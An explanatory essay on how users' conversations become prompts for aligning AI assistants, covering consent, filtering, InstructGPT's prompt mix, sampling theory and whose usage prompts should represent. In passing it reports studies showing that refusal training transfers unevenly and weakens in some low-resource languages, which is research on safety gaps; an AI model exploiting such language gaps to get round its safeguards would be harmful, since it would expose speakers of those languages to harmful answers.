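# Whose usage shapes the prompts used to align AI assistants

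## How users' conversations become training prompts

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad phases. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In alignment training, the developer uses example answers, preferences between answers, or written rules to shape how the model responds to people. During this second phase, the model answers prompts, which are questions and instructions. Developers take some of these prompts from the deployment log, the stored record of conversations between users and a released model, so an assistant's current users supply some of the prompts used to train its successor.

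When researchers asked OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and listed several. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, suspected that the model accepted such questions because few of its training prompts contained a false premise. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. By the same reasoning, an assistant may do worse with languages and occupations that are rare among its users.

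### From a logged message to a model update

When a tenant asks a chatbot to turn angry notes about a broken boiler into a letter to her landlord, her request may be used to train the next model. Developers differ in the details and order of the steps, but public descriptions share a rough sequence, and some requests drop out along the way.

Whether a conversation can become a training prompt depends first on consent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models by hand, and excluded prompts from companies running the models inside their own products. Informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where an alert about training appeared each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model. Today the rules depend on the product and its settings. According to ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Data Use*, a third-party tracker's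 page on OpenAI's privacy policy, OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. By default it does not train on data sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. So a tenant's letter can be used for training if she typed it into ChatGPT with the ordinary settings, but normally not if she typed it into a housing charity's advice tool built on the same model.

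Next the developer deals with personal data. OpenAI discarded any InstructGPT training prompt that contained personally identifiable information. A filter like this would lose the tenant's letter, because it includes an address, and probably most letters like it. Another method removes the personal details and keeps the rest of the conversation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information from old conversations that it replayed to test a new model, not to train one. The prompts that remain after consent and these exclusions form the prompt pool.

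The pool still holds many near-copies, often because software has sent the same template thousands of times. OpenAI looked for these by finding prompts that shared a long opening. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a more exact rule to WildChat, a public corpus of real conversations between users and chatbots, grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group. This rule removes bots efficiently, but it also removes some prompts from larger groups of people who paste in the same form letter or homework question.

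The developer selects the prompt set from what remains. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families and found a few hints of how developers do this. Alibaba's team tagged instructions from a large dataset for Qwen 2 and scored them on qualities such as complexity and completeness of intent. Meta mentioned classifiers that helped it pick "high-quality prompts" for Llama 4. Some selection happens later and is less visible. OpenAI told its labellers, the contractors who wrote and ranked answers, to skip prompts whose task was very unclear and, generally, those that needed expertise they lacked. Rules like these probably favour people who write full, clear requests in a language the labellers know.

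Once a prompt is chosen, the developer gives the model a prefix (the conversation up to and including the user's message), and the model writes a new reply. Sometimes a person or a stronger model writes it instead. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, used chat prompts from WildChat and replaced older models' answers in its data with answers from GPT-4.1.

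The next step is to score the answers. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method in which a second model, the reward model, learns from such rankings to predict which answer people would prefer, and then scores new answers in bulk. Other developers use an AI judge that applies written principles, or a program that checks whether code works. Finally, the training software adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

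### Prompts, judgments and rules

Arguments about "whose values" an assistant has tend to conflate three choices: who supplies the prompts, who judges the answers, and who writes the rules the judges follow. For InstructGPT, these were different groups. Customers wrote most of the prompts, about 40 contractors ranked the answers, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions. A customer such as a tenant asking for help with a letter could supply a prompt but had no vote on which answer was best. The contractors had to guess what she wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

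Other developers have had the same people write prompts and judge the answers. Chalkidis reports that hired annotators did both in the early work on Claude and on Llama 2. Users do both when they press a thumbs-down button, since this provides their prompt along with a judgment of the answer. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that companies train on this feedback in some applications and only use it to compare models in others. Chalkidis concluded that the development teams most likely set the objectives themselves in all six model families.

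Prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics", as Lambert puts it, regardless of who judges the answers. A developer could draw prompts from every country and still have forty people in two regions judge the answers, or recruit a representative panel of judges and show them only requests for marketing copy.

### The training objective

The role of the prompts is easiest to see in the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise:

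J(π) = E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

The letter π (the "policy") stands for the model, treated as a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer. A prompt is x, and x∼D means that training draws it at random from D. An answer is y, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to answers given the prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good y is as an answer to x. E means the expected value, the average over all those random draws. J(π) is the model's overall score, and the goal of training is to find the π that makes it as large as possible. In practice developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point, but D plays the same role.

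D is the prompt distribution, which determines how often each kind of request comes up. It is the only part of the formula that depends on the users.

Take a prompt set that is 96% English, roughly InstructGPT's figure. The objective splits into two parts:

J(π) = 0.96 × (average reward on English prompts) + 0.04 × (average reward on the rest)

Raising the average reward by one point on the non-English prompts adds 0.04 to J. The same improvement on the English prompts adds 0.96, 24 times as much. A model with unlimited capacity and training time could find the best answer to every prompt separately, so the shares wouldn't matter for any prompt in D. Real models use one set of parameters for all prompts and train on a finite number of them, so frequent requests have more influence on what they learn. Training in one language can still improve responses in others. Ouyang and colleagues found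 that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages despite having very little training data in them, though it often answered in English.

The prompt distribution D also affects the reward. OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings of responses to prompts that came mostly from the same customers. The assistant therefore got little training on unusual requests, and the reward model probably scored its responses to them less reliably.

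### InstructGPT's customers

Among the six families in Chalkidis's survey, OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is the one that describes taking prompts from users in any detail. The company could not begin that way. People seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which continued text and was not built to obey requests, so labellers wrote the prompts for the very first InstructGPT model. Some they invented freely, and some they based on uses that applicants had described when asking for access to the API. OpenAI released that model in early 2021 and collected what customers typed into it. The customers' share of the training prompts then grew from stage to stage:

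| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Ranked answers, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts averaged about six per customer, which implies about 5,200 customers. OpenAI capped each customer's contribution to keep heavy users from dominating. Ouyang and colleagues give the cap as 200 prompts per user ID in one place and roughly 200 per organisation in another. They also split the training and test data by customer, so that nobody in the test set had contributed to training. The test therefore measured how the model performed only for new customers of the same service.

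Labellers classed 45.6% of the prompts in the reward-model data as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as brainstorming. The public task collections FLAN and T0, which the researchers compared their model against, had a different mix. More than 96% of the reward-model data was in English.

The researchers gave four answers under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" First, they were aligning to their labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Second, they were aligning to themselves, and therefore to OpenAI, because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. Third, they were aligning to what customers, and sometimes the customers' own users, thought valuable. The interests of these two groups can differ, since a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform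 for as long as possible. Fourth, they cautioned that OpenAI's customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone such models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist initially seeded with its own employees, "biasing the ultimate group toward our own networks".

In survey terms, the last of these four admissions is the most serious. The cap of 200 prompts per user limits how much a heavy user can contribute, but it doesn't bring in people whom nobody at OpenAI, and nobody they knew, would have thought to invite. The researchers wrote that they were not claiming their labellers, their customers or themselves as the right source of preferences.

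### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

Some teams outside the large companies publish their full training recipes. Real chats can be a minority of the data even when a developer openly trains on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of Olmo 3's training data, in which WildChat, a collection of real chats, accounts for 302,406 of about 2.1 million example conversations (14%) and 30,248 of about 150,000 preference pairs (20%). Much of the rest consists of datasets for coding, science, tool use and precise instruction-following.

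Other open recipes rely on synthetic prompts, which a model writes in place of a user. *Rufus-Air* (2026) built its reinforcement learning prompts from public sources and synthetic generation, and commissioned no new human annotation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) drew half of its 200,000 post-training conversations from an NVIDIA chat set of synthetic dialogues. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found few scenario-based decision problems in its two existing sources, so it used a Qwen model to generate a large batch, filtered out the vague ones and kept 3,000.

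The use of synthetic material has clearly grown, but it is harder to establish how much of that growth is in prompts. Chalkidis found that most alignment data was already synthetic by 2025, citing Meta's and Alibaba's own reports, but that finding combines prompts, answers and preference labels. A real person's choice of topic still enters training when a machine answers their question, but not when a machine writes the question.

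The large commercial developers confirm that they use both kinds of data but disclose little more. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", alongside synthetic data. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that the company may train on chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. Anthropic may also include data from its employees' use of internal-only models. InstructGPT's waitlist also began with employees, but nothing public shows how much either company's training now relies on its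 employees' usage.

European law has forced companies to publish some of these statements. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized the lack of meaningful summaries of training data, which the EU's AI Act requires. Enforcement began in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed a month later. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, now counts 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. Its graders gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+.

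Nobody outside these companies can work out D for a leading assistant, and better marks would not change that, because the official template asks for so little about users. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must disclose whether it trained on user interactions, in which modalities (text or images, for example), and through which services. Anthropic answers those questions, but readers still cannot learn how many conversations entered training, what share of the prompts they made up, which countries or languages they came from, or how they were chosen. The languages the company names, including Basque and Breton, are those of its training data as a whole. Chalkidis calls prompt selection "overall under-documented" and found nothing about OpenAI's after InstructGPT.

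### The vocabulary of surveys

Pollsters have long had to reason about people missing from their lists, and their terms apply to prompts with little change. For example, a newspaper might want to know how many of a town's 10,000 adults support a new tram line. Those adults are the *target population*. The paper draws its sample from a directory of landline numbers, the *sampling frame*, which reaches 6,000 of them. The other 4,000 have no landline. If their opinions differ from those of the people in the directory, the poll will have *coverage error*.

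The directory contains 1,000 people under 40 and 5,000 older people. The paper treats each age group as a *stratum*, a group that it samples separately, and calls 200 people from each. A younger person's *inclusion probability*, the chance of entering the sample, is 200/1,000, or 0.2. An older person's is 200/5,000, or 0.04. Suppose 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group support the tram. Pooling the 400 answers gives 45%, which overstates support because younger people are over-represented. To correct this, each answer gets a *weight* of one divided by the person's inclusion probability. Each younger person then counts for 5 people and each older person for 25, and the estimate falls to 35%, the correct figure for the directory.

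The figure may be a poor estimate of support in the town. If 70% of the adults without landlines want the tram, true support is 49%. Weighting by inclusion probabilities can't correct for the absence of these adults, because each weight is one divided by the probability of inclusion, which is undefined when that probability is zero.

For an assistant, the target population is the set of people or requests that the prompts are meant to represent, and the sampling frame is the prompt pool. A user who has opted out is missing from the frame, like the adult without a landline. InstructGPT's cap changed inclusion probabilities within the frame. Suppose a heavy customer had 2,000 eligible prompts and a light one had 20, and OpenAI picked at random up to the limit of 200 (its researchers do not describe how they picked). Each of the heavy customer's prompts then had a 0.1 chance of selection, and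 each of the light customer's was certain to be selected. Weights of 10 and 1 would have restored each customer's share of the original traffic, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such weights. They imposed the cap to get a diversity of uses, so it moved D away from the typical request and towards the typical customer.

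## When the mix of prompts changes the trained model

InstructGPT's cap changed the prompt distribution D, but that matters to users only if the trained model depends on D. There is a good argument that it shouldn't, and if that argument held in practice, a developer could skip most of the sampling work and check only that every kind of request appears at least once.

### The case for ignoring the mix

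A hypothetical model that works like a lookup table has a separate row of answer probabilities for every prompt. Its overall score J is a sum with one term per prompt, each multiplied by D(x), the share of training draws that go to prompt x. Changing the row for the tenant's boiler letter changes only that prompt's term. The row that makes this term largest is the same whether D(x) is 0.9 or 0.0001, so any D that gives every prompt some weight has the same optimum.

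The penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't change this. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective as

U(π) = E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the answer probabilities for prompt x have moved from it, and a larger c makes movement more costly relative to reward. Because the penalty sits inside the average over prompts, the lookup table can still settle each prompt separately. The solution is

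π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/c) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and depends on the prompt, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes of the equivalent constant. D does not appear in the solution.

### Where the argument fails

If D gives a prompt zero probability, J has no term for it, so the answer to that prompt has no effect on J. A user may still send that prompt, and the reply will depend on how training on other prompts changed the shared parameters. The drift penalty offers little protection, since training computes it only on prompts from D. For example, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including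 reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text worked better.

The mix can also matter indirectly, through the penalty. If a team adjusts c until the average drift reaches some target, the final c depends on which prompts the team averages over.

Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models a line from a film, rewarding only the exact words. A model that initially produced the line 3.5% of the time ended at 99.9%, while a smaller one that began at 0.5% reached only 10%. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 prompts and samples eight answers to each, and the model answers some difficult kind of request well 0.5% of the time.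 If that kind makes up 1% of the prompts, the run will yield about four good answers to learn from. If it makes up 20%, the run will yield about 80. A more informative reward can partly make up for a small share of the prompts. When the researchers gave credit for near misses, the smaller model reached almost 50%.

The lookup-table argument also treats the reward as fixed, but a reward model is probably less reliable on rare kinds of request. How much less reliable is an open question. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model whose preference training was entirely in English, and it picked the better of two answers 88% of the time across 23 languages. The reward model was built on a multilingual model, which presumably helped.

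Training a model more on one type of request can do harm if the reward is poor. In an extreme test, Clay and colleagues gave an openly available model random rewards. With 100 maths prompts, its score on school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following fell by two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. The two prompt sets differed in size as well as breadth, but the damage clearly depended on which skills the prompts covered. If a developer increases the share of tax questions without a reward model that can judge tax advice, the trained model could give worse tax advice.

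### Two kinds of request, one setting

The remaining problem is conflict between requests. Suppose users send only quick questions, best answered in 100 words, and requests for letters, best answered in 500. Measure length t in hundreds of words, and let the reward be 20 − (t − 1)² for a quick question and 20 − (t − 5)² for a letter. If the model has a single length setting for everything, and quick questions make up a share p of the prompts, then

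J(t) = p[20 − (t − 1)²] + (1 − p)[20 − (t − 5)²]

Setting the slope to zero gives t* = 5 − 4p. With 90% quick questions, the best setting is 140 words, which scores 19.84 on a quick question and 7.04 on a letter. With an even split, the best setting is 300 words, which scores 16 on both. Neither model is badly trained, because each is the best available for its own mix.

If the model instead has a separate length setting for each type of prompt, both starting at 300 words, it doesn't have to compromise between them. Training moves each setting toward its best length in proportion to that type's share of the prompts. With a step size of 0.05, each step removes 9% of the remaining error for a type that makes up 90% of the prompts, and 1% for a type that makes up 10%.

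| Model | Share of quick questions | Words for a quick question | Words for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared setting | 90% | 140 | 140 |
| One shared setting | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| Two settings, after 20 steps | 90% | 130 | 336 |
| Two settings, after 20 steps | 50% | 172 | 428 |
| Two settings, after 500 steps | 90% | 100 | 499 |

After 500 steps the mix has almost no effect, as the lookup-table argument predicts, but after 20 steps it has a large one. A real assistant is somewhere between these cases. It can usually distinguish a question from a request for a letter, but many of its behaviors, such as how often it adds warnings, probably carry over from one kind of request to another.

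### InstructGPT and the academic collections

The best-known evidence that the mix matters is OpenAI's 2022 comparison of InstructGPT with models trained on academic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Labellers then compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 trained only on labellers' example answers. InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. The researchers pointed to a mismatch in tasks. Academic collections favour classification and question answering because they are easy to mark automatically, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use. Customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming.

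OpenAI's customers weren't unusual in asking for a lot of writing. In *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, Shen and Guestrin (2025) estimate that everyday creative work, such as cover letters and emails, makes up between 28% and 62% of prompts across four sets of usage data.

The 73.4% figure overstates the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT had been through reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models hadn't. The baseline is a fairer comparison because it too had only supervised training. With roughly 13,000 examples, it beat both academic models about 70% of the time. Most of its prompts came from labellers, not customers, so a prompt apparently doesn't have to come from a real user to be useful. But labellers also wrote its answers specifically to show how an assistant should behave, so we can't tell from this comparison how much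 of the advantage came from the prompts.

But the same paper has evidence that a model can handle kinds of prompts that were very rare in its alignment training. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. This evidence is weaker than the win rates because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't count successes. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so alignment training may have made the model better at following instructions in general, while its knowledge of code and other languages came from pretraining.

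### Mixture experiments since 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) varies the mix directly. It compares three versions of one model, trained for the same number of steps but with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. On 500 Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Most of the gain came with the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). The Arena data included answers as well as prompts, so the versions differed in both.

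Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the prompts in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained a model to summarise either Reddit posts or news articles, then tested it on news. The same stronger model wrote the preferred summaries in both cases. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on Reddit posts gave a win rate of 62.9% against human summaries, and training on news gave 78.5%. Training on a tenth of the news data gave 77.1%.

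Most of the skill still carried over, since the untrained model had won only 16% of the time on news. Almost all of it carried over between more similar subjects. Models trained on questions to engineers did about as well on questions to cooks, but they tended to answer like engineers and lost three or four points when the researchers used a judge that looked for the conventions of cooking advice.

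A developer who watches only the average score can easily miss such effects. *Olmo 3* added one kind of data at a time to a base mix, and the average stayed between 27.0 and 30.9. But adding WildChat's real conversations raised a chat score from 5.8 to 19.2, while no other addition raised it above 6.8. Extra instruction-following data raised the instruction-following score from 61.7 to 74.1 and lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. These additions also changed the total amount of data, but that can hardly explain why one score rose while another fell.

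Giving a type of request a larger share of the prompts does not always improve the model's performance on it. In the team's preference training, more coding prompts led to lower coding scores. According to the researchers, how much a model learns from a prompt depends on the contrast between its better and worse answers, which varies by subject. They eventually chose among nine handmade mixes by testing them, and these mixes did better than near-uniform sampling.

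### What carries over to rare languages

Language is the hardest test of whether common prompts can stand in for rare ones. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained two sizes of Llama model to refuse harmful requests after their tendency to do so had been removed. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still got harmful answers, averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

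| Training prompts | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889) | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six widely used languages (17,334) | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages (34,668) | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on English alone produced most of the improvement in both models. It left serious gaps in the larger one, including a 19.8% rate in Slovenian, and training in all twelve languages almost closed them. Some of that further improvement may come from using twelve times as much data. The smaller model did slightly worse with the extra languages, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' general conclusion that English isn't enough doesn't account for this.

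These are European languages with a fair amount of text online. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that safety training often weakens when transferred to languages with little data, and that most studies attribute this to limited coverage in pretraining. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives correlational evidence for a possible mechanism, which is that prompts in such languages connect only weakly with the internal patterns that models form for harmful requests in English. If pretraining is the main limit, adding alignment prompts in Javanese may help Javanese speakers less than the same effort in Slovenian helps Slovenian speakers.

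Leaving a language out of D does much more harm with some training methods than with others. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model on seven languages and tested it on Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data. Imitating translated answers lowered its scores by 5 to 8 points, while DPO on pairs of the model's own answers raised them by up to half a point. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) similarly found that reasoning skills spread between languages better under reinforcement learning than under imitation, and that German prompts gave better results overall than English ones. For safety, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains on four languages and remains effective in unseen ones, whereas earlier methods worked better in the languages they had trained on.

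### Weights that lose their effect

A developer who wants rare prompts to have more influence can weight them more heavily in training without changing the prompt set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of such weighting may not last. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavier class more often. After enough passes through the data, this effect disappeared, and networks trained with very different class weights made mostly the same predictions.

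Weights on training examples matter when a model must trade errors on some examples against errors on others, but a large network eventually makes no errors on its training examples. From then on, training mostly increases the network's confidence. In theory, the boundary between classes in simple networks settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Its position depends on where those examples lie, so counting one of them ten times doesn't move it. The two-setting model behaves similarly, in that the shares affect how fast it learns but hardly affect the result after 500 steps.

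In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan later formally explained why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps. Byrd and Lipton found that some common techniques, including a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the effect. In their one test on text, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to wear off, while developers usually fine-tuned that model for three or four.

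None of these experiments involved an assistant. DPO is the closest to them, because it trains the model to classify which of two answers is better, and a large model could learn to rank every training pair correctly. But Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through their pairs, so weights would probably have kept most of their effect. Weights are more likely to lose their effect in long runs over a small dataset, such as OpenAI's 16 passes through InstructGPT's example answers.

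### Resampling or reweighting

Take a prompt set of 10,000 in which 100 prompts are about housing law, and suppose the developer wants housing law to have 10% of the influence. There are several ways to get there:

- **Reweight.** Each housing prompt counts 11 times. The same 100 prompts now carry a tenth of the training signal, so any oddities in them do too.
- **Repeat.** Each housing prompt appears 11 times. On average this is the same calculation as reweighting, and the theory behind Byrd and Lipton's result predicts that its effect would fade in the same way. In reinforcement learning the model does at least write new answers each time.
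- **Cut.** The developer keeps the 100 housing prompts and 900 of the others. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples did change their networks' predictions, even late in training. The cost is 9,000 lost prompts.
- **Redraw.** The developer goes back to the prompt pool and draws 1,000 different housing prompts and 9,000 others.

Redrawing is the best choice when the pool is large enough, because it adds new situations as well as giving underrepresented prompts more influence. If the pool has only 100 housing prompts, collecting more is better, but moderate weights in a short training run are a reasonable second choice. Weights are still the right tool for estimating an average, such as satisfaction across all users, because their effect fades only in training.

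Whichever method a developer uses, the mix of prompts in the file may differ from the mix that trains the model. In *Olmo 3*, the reinforcement learning software discards any prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, because the model can't learn from it, and replaces it with another. This removes housing questions that the model always gets wrong as well as those it always gets right. The developer should therefore count request types in the batches that update the model.

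## Deciding whom the prompts should represent

Counting the housing questions in a training batch is useful only if the developer has decided how many there should be. The right number depends on the target population, and there are at least six reasonable choices for that population.

### Six possible targets

The simplest option is for the prompts to represent current messages, so that if 3% of messages ask for recipes, 3% of the prompts do too. This is the right choice for forecasting the rate of failures per message, because each message must count equally. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI drew messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the replies to estimate how often the model would misbehave after release. For misbehaviours that became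 at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The best argument for representing current messages in training is that it puts effort where people use the assistant most.

A developer could instead count present users equally, however much each of them writes. This suits a company that wants its assistant to work for as many customers as possible. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives a reason to put users first: a developer's choices affect users' mental health and decision-making, and users come to rely on the developer's judgment but can't adequately protect themselves by changing settings or leaving. If this creates a duty, the developer presumably owes it to every user. But the same paper holds that dependence grows with use, which could justify giving heavy users more weight. *Investigating Affective Use and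 Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that even among power users, most people's conversations rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. If people are counted equally, few of the prompts will come from this small group.

A third option is to represent expected future users. A model trained this winter will be used next year, so its prompts should resemble the requests people will make then. This option makes most sense for a fast-growing product or a model that will stay in service for a long time.

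The prompts could also represent all adults, which suits an assistant that people can't easily avoid, such as one on a government benefits website. Who uses an assistant today depends partly on price, language and luck, and the people on InstructGPT's waitlist weren't representative of everyone who needs help with writing.

An assistant's answers can affect people who never prompt it, such as a tenant whose landlord asks it for an eviction letter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, so an assistant that serves its user to society's detriment is misaligned. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that a system can work almost perfectly for one group and still be misaligned because it does so to the detriment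 of others. Aiming to represent everyone affected is most useful for deciding how an assistant should handle requests that involve third parties.

Finally, a developer can rank requests by how much harm a bad answer would do rather than by how common they are. A request that makes up one in 50,000 messages will probably be missing from a random sample of 10,000, even if a wrong answer could kill someone. Williams and colleagues accept that tests built from deliberately difficult prompts remain crucial for such cases. But somebody has to score the harm, and a landlord and a tenant might disagree about how harmful a bad answer about an eviction letter would be.

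### Messages, conversations and people

Even a developer who wants to represent present usage has to decide what to count. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. Fifty of them each send 200 messages a week across ten conversations, and 70% of their messages are about coding. The other 950 each send five messages a week in one conversation, and 10% of their messages are about coding.

| What the developer samples | Prompts from the 50 heavy users | Prompts about coding |
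|---|---|---|
| Messages | 68% | 51% |
| Conversations, one message from each | 34% | 31% |
| Messages, at most 20 per user | 17% | 20% |
| People, one message from each | 5% | 13% |

The log is the same in every row, but coding falls from half of the prompt set to about an eighth. A single formula covers these cases:

D(x) = Σ_u w_u × n_u(x) / n_u

As before, D(x) is the share of prompts that contain request x. The sum runs over users, n_u is the number of messages user u sent, and n_u(x) is the number of those that contain request x, so the fraction is the share of the user's messages that contain the request. The weight w_u is the user's share of the influence, and the weights add up to one. Sampling messages makes w_u proportional to n_u, and sampling people makes it the same for everyone. Sampling conversations makes it proportional to the number of conversations the user had, provided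 that the user's long and short conversations are about the same things.

Capping each user at c messages makes a user's weight, w_u, proportional to the smaller of c and n_u, the number of messages they sent. A cap of one counts every user equally, and a cap above the heaviest user's total has no effect, so every message counts equally. Any cap in between is a compromise between counting people and counting messages.

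The period a cap covers determines how much of a compromise it is. In one week of the example log, nobody exceeds InstructGPT's cap of 200, so the heavy users would still supply 68% of the prompts. Over ten weeks, each heavy user sends 2,000 messages and each light user 50, and the same cap would cut the heavy users' share to 17%. Over a year, everyone reaches the cap, and the heavy users' share would fall to 5%. A cap is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer gives the period.

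Real logs are at least as skewed as this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found requests for fiction in 34% of about 573,000 English conversations from WildChat, but in only 7.1% of a sample with one conversation per user. The second figure is approximate because WildChat has no accounts, so the researchers used internet addresses and similar prompts to infer which conversations came from the same user. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One person asked more than 30 times for versions of the same time-travel story. A developer who samples WildChat by conversation therefore trains a model heavily on the tastes of a few very active users.

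WildChat is an unusual corpus, but ordinary ChatGPT use is also uneven. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on complete histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 60 conversations, but a minority of heavy users raised the mean to 162.

Because the choice of unit matters so much, OpenAI's economists drew samples in two ways. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one sample from about 130,000 users in proportion to how much each wrote, and another with no more than six messages from each. Outsiders have less choice because OpenAI's public page, *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026), gives most of its figures as shares of messages and leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent.

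Conversations are also an awkward unit, because a person who keeps one conversation going for months counts once, while someone who starts a new one for every question counts many times. But a developer can't ignore conversations, because many messages make no sense alone. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. A sensible procedure is to choose a person, then one of that person's conversations, then one message in it, and to keep everything before that message as the prefix.

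In practice the developer samples accounts and has to treat each one as a person, though some people have two accounts and some use ChatGPT without logging in. Chatterji and colleagues' main samples left out logged-out users, users under 18, and anyone who had opted out of training. "Present users" usually means the adults who remain after exclusions like these.

### How different future users will be

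OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown by the largest proportion in Africa and Asia since July 2023, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Fast proportional growth can still mean few people when the starting number is small. But a prompt set that was 96% English, like InstructGPT's, would now be a poor match for ChatGPT's users.

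Users in new countries also make different requests. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health made up 17.3% of conversations in Brazil and 10.1% in India. The participants did paid online piecework, so these figures aren't national estimates. But they suggest that a developer entering Pakistan should expect requests that are rare in American logs.

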